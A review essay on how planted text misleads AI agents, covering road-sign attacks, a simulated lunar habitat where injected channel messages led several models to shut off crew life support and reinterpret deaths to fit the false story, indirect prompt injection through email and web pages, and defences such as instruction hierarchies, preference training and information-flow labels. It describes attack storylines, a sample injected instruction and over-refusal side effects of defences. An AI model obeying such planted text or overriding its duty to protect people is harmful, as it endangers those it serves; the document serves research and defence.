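A car that ignored every sign missing from its map would ignore 200 genuine signs for each planted one. The sign is more likely to be planted than genuine, by about 7 to 1, only after all three tests. The numbers would differ for real maps and signs, but planted signs are presumably rare everywhere, so a single weak clue will seldom justify ignoring a sign.

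If obeying a sign would mean driving into people the car can see, the car doesn't have to decide whether the sign is genuine, because even a genuine sign wouldn't justify hitting them. A sensible rule would let signs add restrictions but never remove those that follow from what the car itself sees. In one encouraging example, Chang and colleagues reproduced CHAI's rooftop attack. An unprotected Qwen model chose the occupied roof, but with the researchers' defence the agent compared the sign with the people it could see and chose a safe site.

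This rule protects less against a planted sign with an instruction to stop or take a detour. Stopping by mistake is usually safer than continuing by mistake, but not for a car in fast traffic or a drone with a failing battery. None of these studies tested map records or standard sign designs as a defence.

### Deployed vehicles

There seems to be no public report of a deployed vehicle whose language model obeyed a planted written command. One likely reason is that vision-language models are still too slow for many safety-critical driving decisions and mostly play a supporting role, as Ling and colleagues note.

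In the closest case, Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo's driverless taxis to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign on it, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* adds that a taxi drove on once Carr walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers suggested that the car had just stopped for a pedestrian near the road, so Carr repeated the test from the pavement, and the car still stopped. The car responded less consistently at night, according to Carscoops.

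The car may have mistaken the shirt for a real stop sign, which would be sensor deception. Carr suspected that the car mistook him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, stopping was a reasonable precaution, because workers do hold valid stop signs in places where maps don't show one.

A vehicle can also make the opposite error and ignore a real sign. Antipov (2026), in *Красные огни мигали, знак «Стоп» был поднят*, a Russian news report from November, describes a Waymo taxi that drove past a raised stop sign and flashing red lights. The US is to check 2,895 vehicles after an earlier software fix failed. Nothing indicates that anyone had tried to deceive the taxi, but a car that distrusted every sign missing from its map could make the same mistake.

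## A simulated lunar habitat where the sensors told the truth

An agent has to be able to read a planted sign before the sign can mislead it, so the sign experiments never fully separated perception from inference. An experiment with a simulated lunar habitat came much closer. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Josef Habdank changed only the text on one message channel. The AI agents still received accurate readings of the habitat during the attack, so when they switched off the crew's life support, false sensor data was not the cause.

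### How the experiment worked

Each agent ran life support for a crew of four in BioSim, a NASA-derived simulator, and its instructions made it responsible from the start for keeping the crew alive. A full episode lasted 24 four-hour watches, or four simulated days. At every watch, the agent read the habitat's telemetry, adjusted the equipment if it saw a need, and wrote a report.

From the seventh watch on, the attacker's text appeared at the end of the telemetry. The attacker could not alter the sensors, the agent's tools or the simulation. To kill the crew, the agent had to leave the equipment off while successive readings showed the air getting worse.

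Habdank wrote several storylines, each describing a false situation in which the duty no longer applied to this agent. For instance, another station had taken over, the crewed phase had ended, or the whole thing was a rehearsal. None of the storylines argued that the crew should die. The earlier messages didn't ask the agent to change any equipment. Only the later ones named the units to switch off, which remove carbon dioxide and generate oxygen.

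The agents saw the channel labeled as a trusted part of their own commission, as a peer's messages, or as an untrusted source, or with no label. In other episodes, the same channel carried a harmless request to skip the second of two readings that the agent had to take as a check.

Habdank counted commands instead of deaths, because crew members occasionally die at random in BioSim's health model. An episode counted as a shutdown if the agent cut power to at least one of the three units. Of the 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown, 19 had one to three deaths, and none lost all four crew members.

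Of 893 recorded episodes, 720 were valid, and an automated reviewer excluded the rest for technical faults such as incomplete runs. The reviewer was a version of Grok 4.7, one of the models in the test, which is not ideal. But it excluded no Grok 4.7 episodes, and restoring every excluded episode that had received an attack would add only six shutdowns.

### What the agents did

The valid episodes included 288 with lethal storylines, and the agent shut down life support in 90 of them. It restored life support at least once in 45 of those 90, but then switched equipment off again in 26 of the 45. The whole crew died in 30 of the 288 episodes. The whole crew also died in five episodes of a variant that began with the same messages but ended by asking for a change in communications procedure. Life support was off at the end of all 35 episodes.

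The table shows how many episodes contained a shutdown under the lethal storylines.

| Model | Trusted | Peer | No label | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 17 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | not run | 0 of 24 | not run |

These figures pool different storylines, model variants and two versions of the agents' instructions, so small differences between cells mean little. GPT-5.6 looks more vulnerable on an untrusted channel than on an unlabelled one, but those two cells also differ in variant and instructions.

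Claude Sonnet 5 never shut down life support in 13 episodes. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in five of ten episodes. A configuration error dropped part of the channel labelling in Haiku's runs, so its results can't be sorted by trust level. In Haiku's worst case, both carbon dioxide units stayed off for seven watches, until the agent detected that the crew could no longer work and turned one unit back on.

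GPT improved most between versions. With the same instructions and storyline on the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 issued a shutdown in 16 of 17 episodes and GPT-6 in 1 of 33. Grok 4.7 did somewhat better than Grok 4.6 on the less trusted channels, although the samples are too small to be sure. On the trusted channel, both Grok versions cut life support every time and never restored it.

### How much the label decided

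Grok 4.7 received the same attack text under two labels. It shut down life support in all six trusted episodes and in none of the six peer episodes. If the label made no difference, all six shutdowns would fall in the trusted episodes about once in 924 times. The evidence from Grok 4.6 is stronger. On three storylines that it faced under both labels, it shut down life support in all six trusted episodes and none of the 15 untrusted ones, which chance would produce about once in 54,000 times. The mix of storylines differed between the labels, but that could hardly account for so large a gap.

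Compliance varied with the storyline as well as the label. On the peer channel, Grok 4.6 complied in all five episodes with one storyline and in none of the six with another.

Models also defer to labels on ordinary questions. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. Seven of the eight changed between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without the note. In each of the five open models, the note changed the fewest answers when its wording was hedged. The same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert usually had less effect than the note.

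Kumar and Chopra then looked for the cause inside the open models. They found one pattern of internal activity associated with endorsement by a source and another with endorsement by a user, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and agreement with a wrong user by 42. Training a model not to flatter its user may therefore do little to stop it from deferring to a channel marked as reliable.

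*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) found a similar gap for a Gemini model. Gemini accepted a false premise attributed to an academic journal 68% of the time when it arrived as material retrieved by the system. The rate was about 45 percentage points lower when a user cited it. The retrieved version also carried a conspicuous system marker, so the formatting may explain part of the gap. A GPT model in the same test never accepted the retrieved version.

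Added trust doesn't seem to go mainly to true claims, which is what would make it useful. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave models claims that could justify a protected action, such as paying an expense. Each claim was true in one version of a task and false in another, and the model could not see which version it had. Adding authenticated, delegated authority to a false claim made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super choose the protected action 33 to 42 points more often, and the increase was similar for true claims. In a later test, a verified identity without that authority did not raise the rate in any of three models.

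An agent told that a channel carries its own commission has a reason to take orders from it, so this was not all gullibility. The model in Bronder's experiment similarly had a reason to use the record its user had pointed to. The agent's mistake was to also use the label to decide whether the channel's account of the habitat was true and whether anyone could cancel the duty to keep four people alive. Training models to rank instructions by source would not fix this on its own, because the label had already put the attacker's text near the top.

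### A harmless request was no easier to plant

If agents gave special weight to human life, they should have resisted the lethal messages more than the request to skip a reading. Habdank found no sign that any model did. On the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 agents issued a shutdown in 16 of 17 episodes but skipped the reading in only 5 of 17. Most other comparisons were uninformative because they were too small or because both requests always failed or always succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both, which fits equally well with valuing the crew and with ignoring any attempt to change a standing duty.

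The GPT-5.6 result is startling, but the two requests weren't well matched. The harmless one relied on a claim that a rule had expired, which the agent could check against its own instructions. The lethal ones relied on claims about the wider situation that were harder to check, and Habdank had spent longer refining them. The measures also differed, because a shutdown counted even if the agent reversed it within the same watch. If we count only shutdowns still in force at the end of a watch, the figures are 13 of 17 and 5 of 17. A fair reading is that a claim's authority and the difficulty of checking it mattered more than the consequences of obeying it.

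### Harmful actions that the agents worked out for themselves

In 70 of the 90 episodes with a shutdown, the agent cut life support before any message named the equipment. It had accepted a false account of its job and then inferred that doing the job well required the shutdown. Habdank calls this a "derived-action trap". The proportion was highest for Grok, at 34 of 36 episodes across both versions, and lower for GPT-5.6, at 35 of 48.

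Some of those early shutdowns might have been ordinary adjustments, since an agent could sensibly reduce oxygen generation when oxygen is high. Excluding shutdowns that affected only the oxygen unit leaves 65 of 84, nearly the same proportion. The communications variant provides even clearer evidence, because 26 episodes contained a shutdown even though the text never mentioned life-support equipment.

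One Grok 4.6 agent switched off both carbon dioxide units and the oxygen distribution at watch 8. It also shut down oxygen generation, water processing and the ventilation between modules at watch 9, which was more than the attacker ever requested. The equipment names did not arrive until watch 16, and the crew was dead by watch 20.

Agents can go too far in this way even without being told a false story. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of personal software agents, found that agents occasionally interpreted incomplete or ambiguous instructions in extreme ways, deleting files or messages in bulk without asking what the user meant. Agents were also more likely to take harmful actions when triggered by a schedule than when dealing directly with a user, because scheduled agents were reluctant to interrupt anyone for confirmation. The habitat agents also worked on a schedule, which may have made them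 more likely to act on an inference without checking it.

Most of the shutdowns followed text that a filter for dangerous requests would not have blocked. Habdank therefore recommends checking an agent's actions against its standing duties as it acts, and deciding outside the model which channels may change those duties.

Zhu and colleagues tested a check of this general kind. Their tool carried out a protected action only if the request came with valid signatures from the required people. Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick asked for the action without valid proof in 52% and 54% of trials, and the tool refused every time. The strength of such a rule depends on how many signers an attacker has to compromise:

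κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over every group Q whose joint signature permits action x

κ is 1 if any one of three people can approve an action, and 2 if any two of them must approve it. These values hold only if the signers control their credentials separately. Under the second rule, a habitat could not lose its life support through one compromised channel, however trusted. But the tool verifies only who signed, not whether the claim is true, so two compromised signers could still get a false claim approved.

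### Why true readings did not correct the false belief

The agents kept reading accurate telemetry after the shutdowns. It showed carbon dioxide rising and, in many episodes, crew members dying. Whether this could have changed an agent's mind depends on which false claim it had accepted, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds after = odds before × P(reading if the claim is true) / P(reading if the claim is false)

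Suppose an agent puts the odds at 9 to 1 that another station has taken over life support. It switches off the carbon dioxide units, and at the next watch the level has risen. If another station were in charge, it would probably have stepped in, so say this reading has a 5% chance if the claim is true and a 95% chance if it is false. The odds are now about 2 to 1 against the claim. A single accurate reading should be enough for the agent to turn the units back on.

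Now suppose the agent believes that the habitat is a rehearsal with a simulated crew. A faithful rehearsal would show the same rise in carbon dioxide and the same deaths as a real emergency, so the readings are equally likely either way. The odds stay at 9 to 1 however many readings arrive, and a better sensor would not help. Habdank argues that the duty to protect people should not lapse just because an agent cannot disprove a reason for setting it aside.

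The model families responded to the readings very differently. GPT-5.6 agents restored life support at least once in 39 of their 48 episodes with a shutdown. They did so in 20% of the watches after a high carbon dioxide reading and 7% of those after a low one, so the readings seem to have influenced them. Grok agents restored it in only one of 36 episodes. Under the communications variant they restored it 17 times, but always at the watch when a message instructed them to keep life support running, so they were still following the channel.

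One Grok 4.7 agent read that a crew member had died and interpreted the death to fit the false story, describing it in its reasoning as "the expected outcome of the unfunded loops, not a cue to reopen them".

This differs from a more familiar weakness, in which an agent fails to take in what it has just observed. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied 100 cases where agents doing simulated household tasks had overlooked something in plain view, such as a knife on a table. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" or "no" when asked about the overlooked fact. After acting, the agents strongly held a wrong belief. The true observation weakened it slightly, but on average it stayed wrong.

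Their remedy makes the agent write its beliefs down and revise them at each step:

1. The agent states what it expects its last action to have caused.
2. It compares this with what it now observes, and notes any contradiction.
3. It rewrites its description of the situation and chooses the next action from that.

Success rates rose for every agent they tested, by only 0.7 to 8 percentage points for a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by as much as 32 points for a small one. The method would probably do less for the Grok agent. An agent that has cut the carbon dioxide units expects the level to rise, so when it does, the comparison shows no contradiction. The agent's false belief was about what its job was, which a forecast of the air doesn't test.

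An agent can also stick to its plan despite true information that would make its task easier. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where software agents would find them. On one benchmark, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation of a command that returned the full solution in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. On another benchmark, the same model used the solutions about three times as often when it had more room to reason, which suggests that it had often failed to consider them, though some of the behavior might be reluctance to cheat.

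### What the refusals relied on

The agents that refused understood what the messages were leading to. A GPT-6 Astra agent answered the first message, which named no equipment, with "I will not shut down life support for the four living crew." It had worked out the same action as the agents that complied, but rejected it as illegitimate.

In one refusal, the agent cited the plant's physical consistency as a reason to disbelieve the message. Any claim can be put in a message, but the many readings from a working habitat have to agree with one another. People use oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, and the equipment has to compensate for both. If the crewed phase had ended, as claimed in one storyline, the telemetry should not have kept showing four people moving between compartments on a work schedule. The argument is weaker against the rehearsal claim, since a good simulator is physically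 consistent too.

The GPT-6 Astra agent that had refused at the first message later used its knowledge of the controls to correct the attacker, who had described them as isolating a spare console. It replied, "Those ports control the live scrubbers, not console isolation." The one GPT-6 agent that shut down life support had accepted that another station was responsible. It reversed the command a watch later, after reading that carbon dioxide had reached 2.8% of the air.

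A Claude Sonnet 5 agent took a different approach, perhaps the safest one. It observed that "the board reads the same either way" and that it did not need to find out whether the crew was real. This avoids the problem with the rehearsal claim, because the agent's conduct doesn't depend on whether the crew is real, which can't be determined from its instruments.

Some refusals are less reassuring. Grok 4.7 refused the peer message partly because four people were alive and partly because the message had "no command badge". When the same text carried the trusted label, which supplied that badge, Grok 4.7 complied.

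### Limits of the evidence

Habdank chose storylines that had worked during development, mainly against Grok, so the results may make Grok look worse than the other families. The newer models each faced only one lethal storyline. Nobody has tested GPT-6 on the storylines under which a GPT-5.6 variant kept life support off to the end in 15 of 16 episodes.

A model can resist an attack that defeated its predecessor and still fail against a different one. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) replayed 149 attack sessions against four models in a simulated nuclear control room. Each model lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of the sessions. A third of the sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. GPT-6's resistance to a single storyline is therefore encouraging but narrow evidence.

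Most cells also contain few episodes. With no shutdowns in n episodes, the upper end of a 95% interval for the true rate is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). That is 39% for six episodes and about 23% for Claude Sonnet 5's thirteen. These rates apply to language models that control equipment directly, an arrangement that is still unusual in industry. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, lists prompt injection among the risks to industrial plants but places language models mostly in business networks, away from direct control of equipment.

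Some agents recognised the simulation, which is the hardest of the study's limits to assess. In early runs they noticed clues such as placeholder crew names and a stopped clock, which Habdank then removed. After that, the agents no longer called the habitat a simulation in their reports, but they still did in their recorded reasoning. Before any attack text arrived, Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulation" in 54 of 72 episodes, compared with 6 of 84 for Grok 4.6 under the same instructions. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no reasoning, so nobody can tell whether recognising the simulation explains GPT-6's improvement.

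Using such words did not make Grok 4.7 safer. Five of its six trusted episodes contained them before the attack, and all six ended with life support off. Five of its six peer episodes also contained them, and none had a shutdown. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with one study finding that a model's remarks about being tested barely affect its behaviour and another that they make one model refuse more often.

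Recognition could also have made the attack easier. The habitat really was a simulation, so an agent that doubted the crew's existence was correct, although the scenario treated the crew as real. The rehearsal story may have confirmed what such an agent already suspected. Habdank did not test this, so it is unclear how often the same agents would accept the story in a habitat with a real crew.

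## Commands planted in web pages, emails and files

In the lunar habitat, the attacker could send messages directly to the agent. Attackers on the internet rarely can, but they don't need to, because an agent that browses the web, reads mail and opens files will fetch their text itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the conversation between user and agent.

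### How a stranger's sentence becomes an order

Suppose a user asks an office agent to summarise the morning's email. One message is a gardening newsletter with an instruction near the end for any assistant reading it to finish its summary with the word "tulip". The mail tool accurately returns the newsletter, and the agent reads it correctly. If the summary ends with "tulip", the agent has treated a stranger's instruction as if it came from its user. This is reasoning deception, and it can happen without any false information.

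The confusion is possible because a language model receives its whole input as one sequence of text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of message in that sequence: system messages from the application's developer, user messages, the model's own output, and tool results. Special markers show where each message begins, but they are part of the same sequence, and only training makes the model treat the words after one marker differently from the words after another.

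A database program can avoid this problem by fixing the query before it inserts a customer's name, so a name that looks like a command can't change the query. A language model has no equivalent slot for text that it may read but must not obey. Wallace and colleagues compare the result to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges.

The model has to infer who is entitled to give it orders, which it can't tell from a sentence's wording alone. It should follow a request to rename some files by date if the user typed it, or if it appears in a project guide that the user told the model to apply. The same request has no authority if it appears in a downloaded file that the user never mentioned.

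Planted commands can do serious harm in ordinary office software. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could let private data leave an organisation without the user doing anything, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. This is a description of what the flaw allowed, not of an actual theft. Criminals are trying such attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that another firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

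One message can also reach many agents at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. Early agents had little resistance. The 2026 survey cites benchmarks where attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models, and tests of commercial coding agents where they succeeded 50% to 80% of the time.

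### What the training rewards

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that models should learn an instruction hierarchy in which system messages rank above user messages, and user messages rank above anything from a third party. A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranking ones. For example, if a developer sets up a car sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should comply.

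To train a model against commands planted in web pages, they worked as follows:

1. They took existing examples in which a model browsed the web and answered a question.
2. They had a second model insert instructions into the search results.
3. They trained the first model to give the answer it would have given if the inserted text had been absent.

This scheme rewards the model for giving an answer that the planted command hasn't affected. The model gets no extra reward for noticing the command or warning the user about it. In the newsletter example, the ideal summary under this training leaves out both the tulips and the attempt to plant a command.

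The researchers applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, together with examples of instructions that the model should follow. Robustness rose by as much as 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including commands that arrived through tools other than a browser. General abilities stayed comparable. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like attempts to get past its safety rules. Describing the hierarchy in the system message was much less effective than the training.

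Preference training uses pairs of answers instead of a single correct one. SecAlign, an earlier defence of this kind, pairs an answer that completes the user's task with one that obeys the planted command. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

L = −log σ(m), where m = β·[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]

Here y₊ is the unaffected answer and y₋ is the obedient one. π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises m to 2, the loss falls to about 0.13. Training rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers, which it can do by making the unaffected answer more likely or the obedient answer less likely.

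*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this to five levels of authority and weights the training loss by the severity of a violation. Training therefore penalizes the model more for letting a tool result override a platform's safety rules than for a violation lower in the hierarchy.

Both approaches train the model on existing examples. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoDeL* that models trained on a fixed set of obvious commands learn what those commands look like rather than the difference between serving the user and obeying somebody else. Such models fail when the harmful purpose looks like a normal part of the work and takes effect only several turns later.

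They train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a score, against a simulated attacker that changes as the agent improves. The agent gets separate scores for staying safe, making progress on the user's task and using the required format. If safety and progress are worth one point each, an agent that refuses everything gets 1, and so does one that finishes the task but also obeys the planted command. Only an agent that ignores the command and finishes the task gets 2. The simulated attacker looks for commands that still work and favours those the agent notices too late.

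This approach has become popular. *CoER* (2026) also develops attacker and defender together, and *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents against adaptive attackers inside a simulated web. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train its GPT-6 models, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍 (2026), *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

### What the newest tests measured

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to plant commands that work on leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*, written with staff from the British and American government AI institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gray Swan then turned the best attacks into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 1,804 attacks over 37 scenarios, covering coding, tool use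 and control of a computer's screen. An attack succeeds if it causes irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or an unintended payment.

The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. The rest come from Anthropic's card.

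| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen control, no safeguards | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 1, 10, 15 | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 1, 10, 15 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% |
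| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | 15 | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the models from other developers, most of which failed 24% to 53% of the time within 15 attempts. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the card leaves out models that the competitors had attacked directly, and Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special safeguards against injection. The first two rows of the table come from different tests than the rest, so the table doesn't track progress on a single test, but the improvement since late 2025 is still large.

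OpenAI reports its results as the share of attacks resisted. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, the version for paying users, scored 97.13% on indirect injection in October 2026 and 99.99% on conflicts between direct instructions. 鲍 gives 95.80% and 99.79% for GPT-6 Luna, the free version. About 3% to 4% of the indirect attacks therefore still worked. The scores come from OpenAI's own tests, with no stated number of attempts, so it would be a mistake to rank them against Gray Swan's.

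Much less is known about how far this protection hinders ordinary work. Anthropic's card has no matching figure for how often its injection safeguards interrupt a harmless task. It does have figures for a different safeguard, in which an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content flags a request. That happened in 23% of the benchmark runs and roughly half of the coding runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November, so these figures are for the previous version.

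### Why a low rate isn't low for long

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The attacker can also spread the attempts across many people's agents. If a planted command works on one agent in a thousand and the attacker emails it to a thousand agents, the chance that at least one obeys is again about 63%.

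Real attempts aren't independent, as the Opus 4.5 figures show. Starting from 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. After 100 attempts it predicts 99%, but the measured figure was 63%. The model probably resisted nearly every attempt in some scenarios and obeyed quickly in others, so the average doesn't show which scenarios are dangerous. Suppose an agent does ten jobs. Nine are safe, and in the tenth it obeys a planted command 10% of the time. The average is 1%, but an attacker who finds the tenth job is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts.

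The same effect limits partial safeguards. Anthropic runs probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that resembles a planted command. Against one strong attacker in coding tasks, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. How useful the probes are depends on whether somebody notices the failed attempts.

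A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes a public challenge where 6,000 attempts failed. He accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against any system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the 6,000 attempts were a fair sample of future ones, the upper end of a 95% interval for the true success rate would be about 0.06%. At that rate, an email sent to 1,000 agents would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison also says the sample isn't fair, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where everyone in the challenge failed.

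### Attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark contains attacks that worked on some earlier model. A developer can train against similar attacks and improve the score, but an attacker can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that the usual evaluations are flawed because they rely on static lists of attacks, or on weak automatic methods that ignore the defence. A proper test needs an attacker who adapts to the defence.

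Anthropic's card gives an unusually clear example because Gray Swan ran two attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios. Each had 200 attempts per scenario, but the newer one had trained longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
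| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 5 looked several times safer than Fable 5 against the earlier attacker, but did slightly worse than Fable 5 against the stronger one. Testing with a weak attacker can therefore give the wrong ranking of models as well as the wrong estimate of the risk. Coding was also where Fable 5.1 seemed nearly immune on the fixed benchmark, with attacks succeeding in just 0.3% of cases after 15 attempts.

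Every successful attack counted in the 56.87% figure happened while the older substitute model, Opus 4.8, was answering for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and the attacks on it succeeded roughly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the cybersecurity filter had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous. The test does show that this safeguard against one threat made the product weaker against another. Anthropic says it is working on the interaction.

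Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, and that seems right. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker rarely knows how a company has set up its agent and risks discovery with every failure. But Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models and ran it on the newer ones in the table without adapting it to them. The risk to an ordinary user is presumably far below 57%, but it could be higher than the 1% from the fixed benchmark.

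Results vary just as much by task. In screen control, where the attacker again had 200 attempts per scenario, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. In a browser test with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards.

Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added new attacks, and Anthropic's card lists nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks than before. These additions probably explain most of the rise, although the September test also let older models answer some requests. The Decoder's article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt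 injection may never be fully solved.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

If a model can't reliably tell an order from quoted text, the software around it can limit the damage. Anthropic's "auto mode", now the default in its coding agent, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both the probes, which examine the model's input, and the classifier, which examines its tool calls. Both rely on learned judgements, though, and each has its own error rate.

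Information-flow control replaces the judgement with a fixed rule. Microsoft's FIDES uses it to block indirect prompt injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The general idea is easiest to follow with the invoice agent:

1. The software labels every piece of information with a level of trust, say 2 for the user's words, 1 for the company's supplier records and 0 for incoming email.
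2. Anything computed from several pieces takes the lowest label among them: label(f(a, b)) = min(label(a), label(b)).
3. Each action has a minimum. A payment might require a recipient with a label of at least 1.
4. Before the tool runs, an ordinary program compares the labels with the minimum. It refuses the payment or asks the user if they fall short.

An account number from an email can't meet the requirement, however persuasive the email is, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker. The five-level training described earlier is based on the same idea, that low-ranking text must not override higher-ranking text. Training only makes violations less likely, whereas a program that checks labels prevents them, as long as the labels are correct and the rules cover the action.

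A strict system makes the agent less useful. Once the model has read an email, the email may influence everything the model writes afterwards, so the system has to give all that output a label of 0. The agent can then barely act on its mail. Designers can recover some of the lost usefulness by passing the email to a second model that has no tools and can return only a value of a fixed kind, such as a date or an amount. The main model never sees the email's text, so it can't follow commands planted there.

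Some tasks can't be completed under this design because an email has to determine what the agent does, as in "Do whatever Maria asks in her last message." "Pay the invoices that are due" still works, because the user's request determines the action and the emails only fill in details. If 15 of an office's 100 daily tasks are of the first kind, a strict design finishes 85 and hands 15 back to the user for approval. People who approve requests all day may stop reading them, which would bring back part of the risk. Cruder filtering loses even more useful work. In the experiments with printed signs, a filter that removed embedded instructions cut the use of helpful text to zero.

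Such designs also let a corrupted supplier record through, because its label would still be 1. They have received relatively little study. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers and found that those on attacks outnumber those on defences by 3.9 to 1, and that only 4.7% of the 85 deal mainly with the layer where an agent acts. The open problems they identify centre on containment.

### Judgement or a rule

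A model can resist planted commands because it has worked out who is entitled to instruct it, or because it has learned the rule that text from a tool is never an order. The results so far can't fully separate these explanations, but most of the evidence points to the learned rule.

In the original training, Wallace and colleagues taught the model a rule to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using tools, which they named as something to refine later. Ideally, they wanted it to follow an instruction on a web page if it served the user's request, such as a prompt to click through to the score the user had asked for. Their tests for excessive refusal wouldn't have shown whether the model ignored useful instructions like this one, because every harmless request in the tests came from the user rather than from a tool result.

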